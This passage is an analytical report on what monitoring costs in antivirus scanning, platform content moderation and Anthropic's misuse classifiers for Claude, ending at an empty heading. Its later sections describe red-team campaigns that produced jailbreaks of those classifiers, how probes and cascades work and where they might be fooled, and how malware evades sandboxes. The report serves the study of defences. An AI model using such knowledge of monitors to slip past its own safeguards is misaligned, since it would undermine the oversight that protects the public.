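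A slowdown also doesn't measure how much extra computing a scanner uses. *Antivirus performance characterisation* traced events in the operating system and found that tasks spent most of the extra time waiting, especially for data from the disk, while additional processor work caused a smaller part of the delay. AI developers' overhead figures count computation, so a 5% slowdown on a laptop and a 5% overhead on a model are only loosely comparable. For the laptop's owner, the main effect is waiting, and there is no noticeable delay when the machine would have been idle anyway.

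Scanners that slow a computer more do not reliably protect it better. McAfee's product detected all the malware in AV-TEST's May–June test and slowed the computer much less than average. In the March–April round that Selinger describes, EnigmaSoft's product earned full marks for speed but had the lowest protection score of the 14 tested. Protection seems to depend more on engineering, and on what each company already knows about the world's files, than on how much work the scanner does on the device.

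False alarms are very rare in these tests. Selinger reports that 13 of the 14 products wrongly flagged at most two of more than 1.5 million harmless applications, a rate several times lower than the one in 100,000 that Axelsson doubted intrusion detectors could reach. The other product, EnigmaSoft's, raised 15 false alarms and blocked two harmless programs. Reuse also helps here, since an antivirus company can test a new signature on a huge collection of harmless files before sending it to customers. The rate is probably higher for obscure programs missing from such collections.

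### New variants and shared detections

Antivirus companies must deal with hundreds of thousands of malicious files a day. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives the company's average as 500,000 a day for the year to October 2025, 7% more than the year before. AV-TEST's *Malware* page says the laboratory registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. The page gave the same number in April 2022, so the figure is only a rough guide.

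Most of these files are repackaged copies of existing malware. A tool called a packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the program in memory when the file is run. Changing the encryption key turns the same malware into a file with a new hash and almost no bytes in common with the old one. An attacker's server can do this automatically in well under a second and can produce a different file for every victim. Making a new variant therefore takes almost no effort, though writing malware that behaves in a new way still takes work.

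Counts of new malware can jump without any comparable rise in attackers' effort. WatchGuard recorded 1,548% more new malware in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third. An attacker could produce a jump like that by turning on an automatic repacker.

Antivirus companies responded partly by sharing samples, both directly and through services such as VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that runs any submitted file through dozens of scanners. When one customer encounters a new file, the company can also analyse it and send the verdict to all its other customers within minutes.

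The analysis itself is affordable. At three minutes per file, analyzing 500,000 files a day takes 25,000 hours of sandbox time, or just over 1,000 virtual machines running continuously. At an assumed five cents an hour for each machine, that costs about $1,250 a day, or $460,000 a year. A company also has to examine unfamiliar files that turn out to be harmless. If these increased the workload tenfold, the cost would be $4.6 million a year, or less than five cents per user for a product with 100 million users. Engineers and analysts surely cost far more than the machines.

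Sharing hashes does not help against a file made for a single victim, so the scanner has to look for something that all the variants have in common. It can run the file in an emulator until the file unpacks itself, then search the restored code, which a packer usually leaves unchanged. A behavioural rule can detect ransomware without examining its code, because ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files however it is packed. WatchGuard found that 23% of the malware it detected in 2025 had got past its traditional signatures and had to be caught by other methods.

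Attackers respond to these methods too. Some malware checks whether it is running in a virtual machine and does nothing if it is. Other malware waits longer than a sandbox is likely to run, so a company that wants to catch it has to pay for longer runs or speed up the simulated clock.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

Fred Cohen, who did much of the earliest research on computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no program can detect all viruses without error. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

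The proof starts by assuming that a perfect detector exists, one that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that contains the detector and runs it on the program's own code. The program stops without doing anything if the result is "virus", and infects another file if the result is "not a virus". Both results are therefore wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

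The construction resembles something attackers really do. They can buy antivirus products, test their malware against them and release only the versions that pass.

We can infer very little about cost from Cohen's result, however. It guarantees that every scanner will make a mistake on some program or sometimes fail to finish, but the mistakes could be limited to strange programs that nobody writes. The result is consistent with the low error rates in the laboratory tests, and it does not imply that the cost of scanning must keep rising.

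A defender can also avoid the theorem by asking an easier question, such as whether a program will infect a file in its first minute on a particular machine with particular inputs. A sandbox can answer this by running the program for a minute, which takes about as much computation as running it normally for that long. The result covers only that minute and those inputs, so malware that activates on a later date would still pass.

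A company can also accept false positives and let its computers run only programs on an approved list. This blocks every unknown virus that arrives as a separate program. Checking the list takes very little computing power, but staff have to wait for someone to approve each new tool, and malicious changes to approved software are still a risk.

The same reasoning applies to AI monitors that try to predict from a program's code everything it will ever do. A monitor that checks each action as an agent attempts it has an easier job, though it still has to work out whether the action is harmful.

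### The CrowdStrike outage

Monitoring software sometimes causes damage itself. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, combines malware detection with behavioural monitoring and is popular with large organisations. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything and stop malware early. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

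On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update to Falcon's detection rules. One rule referred to a 21st input, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, because Falcon loads early in the startup process. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. In many cases a technician had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

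Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. It still caused widespread disruption because those devices included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at around $500 million. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that.

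Fortune 500 losses alone, at $5.4 billion, come to about $635 for every machine that crashed. They are also about 1.8 times CrowdStrike's total revenue in the previous financial year (roughly $3.06 billion). If a failure of this size happened once every ten years, it would cost those companies an average of $540 million a year, or about 18% of that revenue. That rate is a guess, but benchmarks of scanning speed leave out this cost entirely.

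The retailer Target had switched off automatic deletion to avoid this kind of interruption. A blocking monitor for AI could cause one too. If the monitor fails, the developer has to either stop the model, which could affect every customer at once, or let it run unmonitored.

Releasing updates gradually reduces the risk. CrowdStrike sent the faulty rules to all its online customers at once, and afterwards introduced staged releases, in which a small group of machines receives new rules first. But everyone else then waits longer for protection against malware that may already be spreading.

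## Content moderation on large platforms

Content moderation is checking what users post against a platform's rules and the law, and deciding whether to remove it, show it to fewer people or leave it alone. The same words can be a joke between friends or a threat to a stranger, so social media companies constantly need people to judge posts, which antivirus companies seldom need for individual files. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published an annual safety budget and detailed counts of its decisions, so its costs are easier to estimate than most.

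### From upload to appeal

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to report regularly on their moderation. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, describes a cascade of checks that starts with users' behaviour. Rate limits cap how fast an account can post, which stops many bots before any software has to examine their posts.

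Facebook then compares the upload with text, images and videos it has already found to break its rules. The exact hashes that malware scanners use would miss a resized photo, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which barely change after small edits to a picture. After one reviewer decides that a photo breaks the rules, the platform can remove thousands of copies.

Machine-learned classifiers handle content that matches nothing on file. Each estimates how likely an item is to violate a particular policy. Depending on the estimate, Facebook leaves the item alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a reviewer. Software ranks the items awaiting review by how severe they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, so a nasty comment with few readers can wait.

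The reviewer decides on the item and records which policy it violated, and Meta uses these records to train its classifiers. People also check a new classifier's decisions before Meta lets it act on them, so even automatic decisions require some human labour. Users can appeal if Facebook removes their post or rejects their report. If Meta stands by its decision, EU users can take the dispute to an independent body.

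Harmful content is much more common on a social network than intrusions are in Axelsson's example. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.15–0.16% of what people viewed on Facebook in late 2025, about 75 times the base rate Axelsson assumed.

### Safety spending as a share of revenue

In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta, then still called Facebook, had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security and would spend more than $5 billion on it that year, as ITWeb reported. The company's accounts for 2021 show revenue of $117.9 billion and total costs of $71.2 billion. Spending on safety and security was therefore about 4% of revenue, or 7% of costs.

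Neither percentage is closely comparable to the monitoring overhead that AI developers report. The best denominator in Meta's accounts for that comparison is "cost of revenue", which is mostly the expense of running data centres and delivering the service. It came to $22.6 billion, so the $5 billion was an overhead of about 22%. The $5 billion also paid for work other than moderation, such as catching hackers and foreign influence campaigns.

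The share seems to have been fairly steady up to then. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) gives total safety spending since 2016 as more than $13 billion, which is also about 4% of revenue from 2017 to mid-2021. The trend since then is less clear. Meta's undated page *Preventing Election Interference* gives a total of more than $20 billion and still puts the headcount at around 40,000. Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025. If it still spent $5 billion on safety that year, the share would have fallen to 2.5%, and keeping it at 4% would have taken about $8 billion.

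Meta also reduced its moderation work in January 2025. It ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and focused its automatic scanning on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would mostly wait for a user report. Meta argued that it had been removing too much, and estimated that one or two in ten removals had been mistakes. Fact-checking continued in the EU, where Facebook demoted about 9 million posts as fact-checked misinformation in the first half of 2025.

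### Decisions and errors in the EU

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts (not counting ads or Marketplace listings) in the EU in those six months, 81% of them automatically. The table, calculated from Meta's figures, shows how much that share varies by type of violation.

| Violation | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Posts restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
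| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All violations | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.3 million | 35% |

Appeals over nudity succeeded about three times as often as appeals over bullying. Software makes most of the nudity decisions and people make most of the bullying decisions, so software may be making more mistakes. But nudity appeals may be easier to win, since a second reviewer can see at a glance that a picture shows a statue rather than a person.

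Appeals reveal only some of the errors, because users appealed roughly one removal in ten. Meta prefers to measure errors by the share of automatic actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram. The rate for ordinary Facebook posts was higher in every EU language, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate is probably lower because it includes closed accounts. Facebook closed 109 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically, and the owners of fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

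TikTok relies even more on software. It removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Social Media Today. A year earlier, before the company started counting comments, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* covers the second half of 2025, when TikTok removed 112 million items and found that 97.6% of its automatic decisions were correct. The other 2.4% amounts to about 2.5 million wrong decisions.

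These figures mostly concern content that platforms removed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) provides data on the harm they missed, drawn from what eight platforms reported about their automated systems for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a detection rate of only 52%. Both can be true after rounding because nearly all content is harmless, so even a monitor that never flagged anything would be right almost every time. Instagram reported a detection rate of 73% and TikTok reported 94%.

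The platforms may not have calculated these rates the same way. YouTube reported detecting 0.15% of violations in users' content, which is hard to believe. Trujillo and colleagues also found that platforms' reports often differed from the EU's database of individual decisions. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative, while the database listed 169 million.

Users and independent bodies also check platforms' decisions. Users have appealed 165 million decisions to platforms under the DSA and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. Users brought those cases because they disagreed with the platform, so the error rate across all such decisions is probably much lower. When people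 who had reported a Facebook post asked Meta to look again, it removed the post about 10% of the time.

### The cost of a human decision

Meta does not publish the cost of a human decision, but its EU report allows a rough estimate. Subtracting automatic removals from all removals leaves about 4.5 million posts, 4.8 million Marketplace listings and 3.4 million accounts on Facebook. Another 2.2 million human actions concerned ads and business accounts on Facebook and Instagram together. These figures omit Instagram's posts, listings and accounts. Instagram reported about a third as many actions as Facebook in the following half-year, so it seems reasonable to add a third to the Facebook-only figures, which brings the total to about 19 million human decisions to restrict content or accounts.

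Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages, plus 4,600 who review material that requires no language skills, such as nudity. The Spanish and Portuguese reviewers and those 4,600 handle content from around the world. If these three groups spend a fifth of their time on EU content, Meta has the equivalent of about 4,700 full-time reviewers for the EU. At an assumed $50,000 a year each, including the contractor's margin, office space and support, they cost about $118 million for six months, or roughly $6 per restriction.

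Reviewers also decide to leave some items up, and Meta does not count those decisions. If they leave up four items for every one they restrict, a decision costs about $1.25. Each reviewer would then make about 180 decisions a day, or one every two and a half minutes. A decision that took ten minutes would cost $5, the figure assumed earlier for a person reviewing an item in an AI cascade.

The same method gives about $15 per human removal for TikTok, which had 3,738 moderators in the EU and made about 6 million removals without automation. TikTok's moderators may spend more of their time on items they leave up.

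The estimate for Meta could well be too low. Language models could save the company billions of dollars a year by replacing human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The roughly 12,500 reviewers in the EU report would cost only about $630 million a year at $50,000 each. Meta has more reviewers for other languages, but it may also pay more than $1.25 per decision.

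Computing costs far less than labour. A classifier with 100 million parameters does about 200 billion FLOP to read 1,000 tokens, which costs about $0.0000003 on a chip that costs $2 an hour and sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second. Meta says people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Running the classifier on 300 billion pieces would cost less than $100,000 a quarter. A hundred such classifiers would cost about $8 million, compared with about $157 million for the 12,500 reviewers. Video needs much more computing than text, so the real gap is smaller. But if people reviewed everything at $1.25 an item, one quarter would cost $375 billion, nearly twice Meta's annual revenue.

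### Context and rare languages

Human reviewers spend much of their time on posts that have to be judged in context. Bullying and violent threats made up 9% of the posts that Facebook removed, but 40% of those removed without automation. A nude photo usually breaks the rules no matter who posts it, but to judge an insult, a reviewer may have to read the rest of the conversation and work out whether the two people are friends, whether the insult is a quotation, and whether a word is a slur in their country.

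Moderating rare languages is expensive because some of the cost is fixed. A week has 168 hours, so a platform needs about five full-time people to keep one reviewer on duty around the clock. At $50,000 each, that is $250,000 a year for a language, however few people post in it. Classifiers are also harder to train for rare languages, because Meta trains them on reviewers' past decisions and has far fewer of these in Estonian than in English.

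Platforms provide less review in these languages. Meta had three reviewers each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Latvia had about 370,000 Facebook users per Latvian-speaking reviewer, while Germany and Austria together had about 58,000 per German-speaking reviewer. According to Euronews (2024), in early 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, none for Maltese or Irish, and eight for Croatian who also covered Serbian.

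The error figures do not show clearly how much this matters. Maltese had the highest reversal rate of any EU language on Facebook, but Italian was close behind at 23.1%, and Irish was among the lowest at 6.3%. The low Irish rate might mean that the software makes few mistakes in Irish, that few people appeal, or that nobody at Meta can read the posts well enough to overturn the decisions.

### Harm to reviewers

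Reviewers can spend whole shifts looking at violence, suicide and child abuse. Meta requires its contractors to provide counselling and a 24-hour support programme. Meta's spending therefore includes some of the cost of protecting reviewers, but not most of the cost of the illnesses the work causes.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had traumatised them. The settlement covered about 11,250 people, or about $4,600 each before legal fees. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators from one workplace with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to court filings that became public in December 2024. They were among 185 people suing Meta and its contractors, so the rate among all moderators is unknown.

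If a year of this work left one reviewer in ten with an illness that cost $50,000 in treatment and lost earnings, the harm would add an average of $5,000, or 10%, to the annual cost of each reviewer. Low wages also shift costs from the platform to its reviewers. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how Meta outsourced moderation to Kenya to save money and how Sama, its contractor there, gained a reputation as a sweatshop.

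### Replacing reviewers with language models

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside reviewers and more on AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), Meta expected the change to take a "few years" and planned to keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over closed accounts and reports to the police.

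The change has been quick. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some kinds of content by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*). The number of Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in the next report, according to Social Media Today. TikTok has 3,738 moderators, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

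Price is an obvious reason to switch from human moderators to language models. Having a model read a post and the relevant policy, 2,000 tokens in all, costs $0.004 at the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier for sorting network alerts. A human decision costs $1.25, about 300 times as much.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. These figures are relative, so if reviewers made ten mistakes in every 100 removals, the AI would make 8.7. The averages could hide poor results in particular languages.

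*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), by contrast, found that human reviewers were more accurate than GPT, Gemini and Llama models at judging whether advertisers would want to appear beside videos in several languages. The difference was greater on complicated cases, and the models had trouble with some languages. Small models were as accurate as large ones and cost much less. Models have improved a lot since August 2025, so the comparison probably underestimates the models Meta can use now.

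The trouble with languages may have lasted, however. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises the Guardian's November 2026 interviews with Meta employees, who said automated tools still struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Layoffs had cut some teams by at least half. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, though people may simply have become more likely to report takedowns to the group.

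A platform that uses language models still has to decide which of their decisions a person should check. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) weighs the cost of a review against the cost of an error. In the simplest version, and assuming that the reviewer is always right, a review is worth paying for when

chance that the model is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of a review.

If a review costs $1.25 and a mistake costs $25, the model should escalate every item it has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong. If a mistake costs only $2.50, the threshold rises to 50% and people review far fewer items. The platform decides what a mistake costs, and it may count only the part it pays.

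### Spending and the cost of reliable moderation

Meta's 4% may therefore reflect what regulators and advertisers demand more than what reliable moderation would cost. A platform has a strong incentive to remove content that would drive away advertisers or lead to a fine, and less incentive to remove the rest. DSA fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta in 2025, so spending $5 billion a year to avoid them could be worthwhile even if moderation missed a lot of harmful content.

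Platforms also control much of their own moderation workload. The European Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, which they can change. Meta changed its terms in January 2025, so it could moderate less even if users posted the same things.

Scam ads are harder for Meta to defend because they bring in money. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had projected, in internal documents, that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites documents leaked to Reuters as evidence that Meta tried to slow official scrutiny of scam ads instead of fighting their spread. Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but these figures don't show how many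 it missed.

Reducing wrongful removals would be fairly cheap. At $1.25 each, having a person check all 19.3 million posts that Facebook removed automatically in the EU in a half-year would cost about $24 million. Finding missed harm costs much more, because someone has to search through what the platform left up. Having people review the most suspicious 1% of 300 billion items a quarter would cost Meta about $15 billion a year, three times its 2021 safety budget.

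A language model could read the same items for about $50 million a year. Much more thorough moderation may therefore have become affordable, at least in the languages that the models handle well. But Meta expects AI to save it billions of dollars a year, so its spending on moderation could fall while a lot of harmful content stays up.

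## Anthropic's misuse classifiers on Claude

Anthropic built its classifiers for Claude mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do a similar job to Facebook's classifiers, but they look for something much rarer than nudity or spam, and they have to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Sharma and colleagues, who built the first generation of classifiers, concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. In the researchers' simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting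 one at ten steps in a row is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%.

### The first generation

Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. Claude may, for example, explain the properties of household chemicals but not help purify restricted ones. A language model writes example requests and replies for each category, and software varies their language and style. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on these examples. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate new examples, whereas Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' past decisions.

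The first generation had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other scored the reply after every token and could stop it partway through. In a sample of prompts from people trying to break the system, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers guarded. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it was unusable because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

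For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, added many more permitted topics to the constitution and reset the thresholds. The new classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed for inference. In Anthropic's automated tests, they reduced the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

The classifiers also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. This figure is uncertain because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. It also applies to a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved methods had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, more than four times as high.

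Anthropic then let the public attack the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, on top of $95,000 for the attacks on the prototype.

The overhead fell as a percentage of the model's running cost when Anthropic released a larger model, although the classifiers themselves cost as much as before. Claude Opus 4 cost customers five times as much per token as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An outside estimate therefore put the overhead at about 4% for Opus 4, down from about 20% for Sonnet, assuming the prices reflect what the models cost to run. The overhead would be 10% if Opus 4 was only twice as expensive to run.

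### Reusing the model's own computation

A separate classifier has to compute its own representation of a text's meaning, although the guarded model has already computed one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two ways of avoiding this duplication in 2025.

One was a linear probe, which multiplies each of a layer's activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Training the probe means finding weights that separate harmful from harmless examples. The researchers trained it on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

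They tried three versions. The first averages the activations over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long document has little effect on the result. The second scores every token and uses the maximum of a running average of the scores. The third ends the prompt with a question about whether the text is harmful and reads the activations there. This takes more compute because the guarded model must process the extra tokens.

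The other method was to retrain a copy of the model's final layer to output "harmful" or "not". The copy takes its input from the layers below, so it adds only one layer's worth of computation. Engineers can train and update the copy without changing the model that customers use.

| Monitor | Illustrative cost, as a share of the guarded model | Detection at low false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
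| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% | About as good as the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifiers of four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Better with size |

Retraining the last two, four, eight or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. The lower layers seem to have already extracted most of the information a monitor needs.

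Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used these monitors as the first stage of a two-stage cascade. The second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. The running-average probe and the retrained layer each reduced the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed some harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

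However, nobody had designed attacks against these monitors. Some of the test prompts came from people attacking other classifiers on newer Claude models, who did not know about the probes. An attacker who knows about a probe might find it easier to fool than a separate classifier, especially because the probe is part of the model under attack. The study also covered only prompts, not replies.

### The second generation

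Anthropic announced a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reached the final design in three steps and had people attack each version. In the table, the previous generation's compute is 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

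| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

The exchange classifier reads each reply together with the prompt that led to it, because some harmful replies look harmless on their own. This halved the rate of vulnerabilities. It also increased the cost by 50%, because checking replies now required a model the size of Haiku instead of a smaller one.

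The two-stage cascade, whose small first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute a factor of three to the main classifier alone, which was based on a newer model and ran more efficiently. Adding the first stage therefore reduced the cost by less than a factor of two.

The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads every layer of the guarded model. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two work well together because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

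The probe has to judge replies before they are finished, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Because harmful replies often start with a harmless introduction, ordinary training would teach the probe to flag such introductions even in harmless replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

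Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of early 2025. The previous generation was refusing only 0.073% of traffic by the time of the redesign, so the drop from there was about a third. The production system refuses more traffic than the two-stage cascade did. Its 0.05% rate comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial that recorded what the classifiers would have blocked without blocking it.

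The evidence that the production system is harder to break is weaker than it appears in the table, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the system were no better than the two-stage cascade, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but people often refine one idea over many attempts, so the uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the questions and the prizes between some of the tests.

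The results show fairly clearly that Anthropic made its classifiers almost 30 times cheaper without making them noticeably easier to bypass. A possible exception is the two-stage cascade, for which experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why the probe costs almost nothing

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process each token through a series of layers. Suppose a model has L layers, each producing d activations per token. A typical layer has about 12d² parameters: 4d² for attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and 8d² for the processing that follows. At two operations per parameter, each layer needs 24d² operations per token and the whole model needs 24Ld².

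A probe on all layers has one weight for each of the L × d activations. It does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2Ld operations per token. So

probe cost / model cost = 2Ld / 24Ld² = 1 / (12d).

At a width of d = 4,096, this is 1 in 49,152, or about 2 in 100,000. The number of layers cancels out, and the probe's share of compute falls as models get wider. The formula leaves out the extra computation that attention requires on long texts, so the probe's true share is even smaller.

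If the whole system uses about 1% as much compute as the guarded model, the probe's 0.002% is about one part in 500 of the monitoring compute. The second stage accounts for almost all of the rest. The relative compute figures fit this well. Under the cascade formula, the production system's relative compute of 3.5 implies that running the second stage on all traffic would take 3.5 / 0.055, or about 64. The two-stage cascade used the same kind of second stage, and its figure of 27.8 also implies about 64.

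The cost of the system is therefore nearly proportional to the escalation rate. If Anthropic added probes for nine other kinds of harm, the probes themselves would cost almost nothing to run, but if each escalated a different 5.5% of traffic, more than half of all exchanges would go to the second stage and the overhead would rise from about 1% to about 10%. A developer that wants broad coverage at low cost needs probes that rarely escalate harmless text.

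### From 3.5% to "about 1%"

Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 is close to the product of two published percentages:

3.5% × 23.7% = 0.83%.

The calculation combines figures for different models, though. The 23.7% figure was for Haiku classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The previous-generation system in the later comparison guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one of its two classifiers was smaller. The production system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, not Opus 4.0.

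Prices offer a rough check on the overhead. Haiku 4.5 costs customers a third as much per token as Sonnet 4.5 and a fifteenth as much as Opus 4.0, so running it on 5.5% of traffic would add about 1.8% to Sonnet's costs and 0.4% to Opus's. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute. Escalated exchanges are probably longer than average, since a long exchange gives the probe more chances to react, and their length would raise both estimates. Still, an overhead of about 1% is plausible for either model, give or take a factor of two or three.

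### What the 1% covers

The 1% covers protection against weapons of mass destruction, a small part of what people might misuse Claude for. It doesn't include monitoring for fraud, harassment or most hacking.

Anthropic tested the classifiers mainly against universal jailbreaks, but an attacker who needs only one answer has an easier task. The eight test questions may also not resemble what a real attacker would ask. The testers used a chatbot, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours with files and tools.

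Anthropic has since added a monitor that uses little computation and has much broader coverage. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation after it responds. The system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude writes a brief assessment that includes the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case. Like a probe, this saves computation by reusing work the model has already done. The model keeps its intermediate results for the conversation in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens.

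Zhang and colleagues do not give the overhead as a percentage. If the instruction and the assessment total 100 tokens and Claude has just processed 2,000 new tokens in the conversation, the overhead is about 5%. For an agent that processes 20,000 new tokens before each assessment, it is 0.5%.

On Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Its false positive rate was 1%, or 20 times the share of traffic that the production classifiers refused on Sonnet 4.5. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. That many errors would be unacceptable in a monitor that blocks responses, but they matter less here because Claude has already answered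 and the flags only help decide what to investigate. Self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

### Rerouted requests on Claude Fable 5

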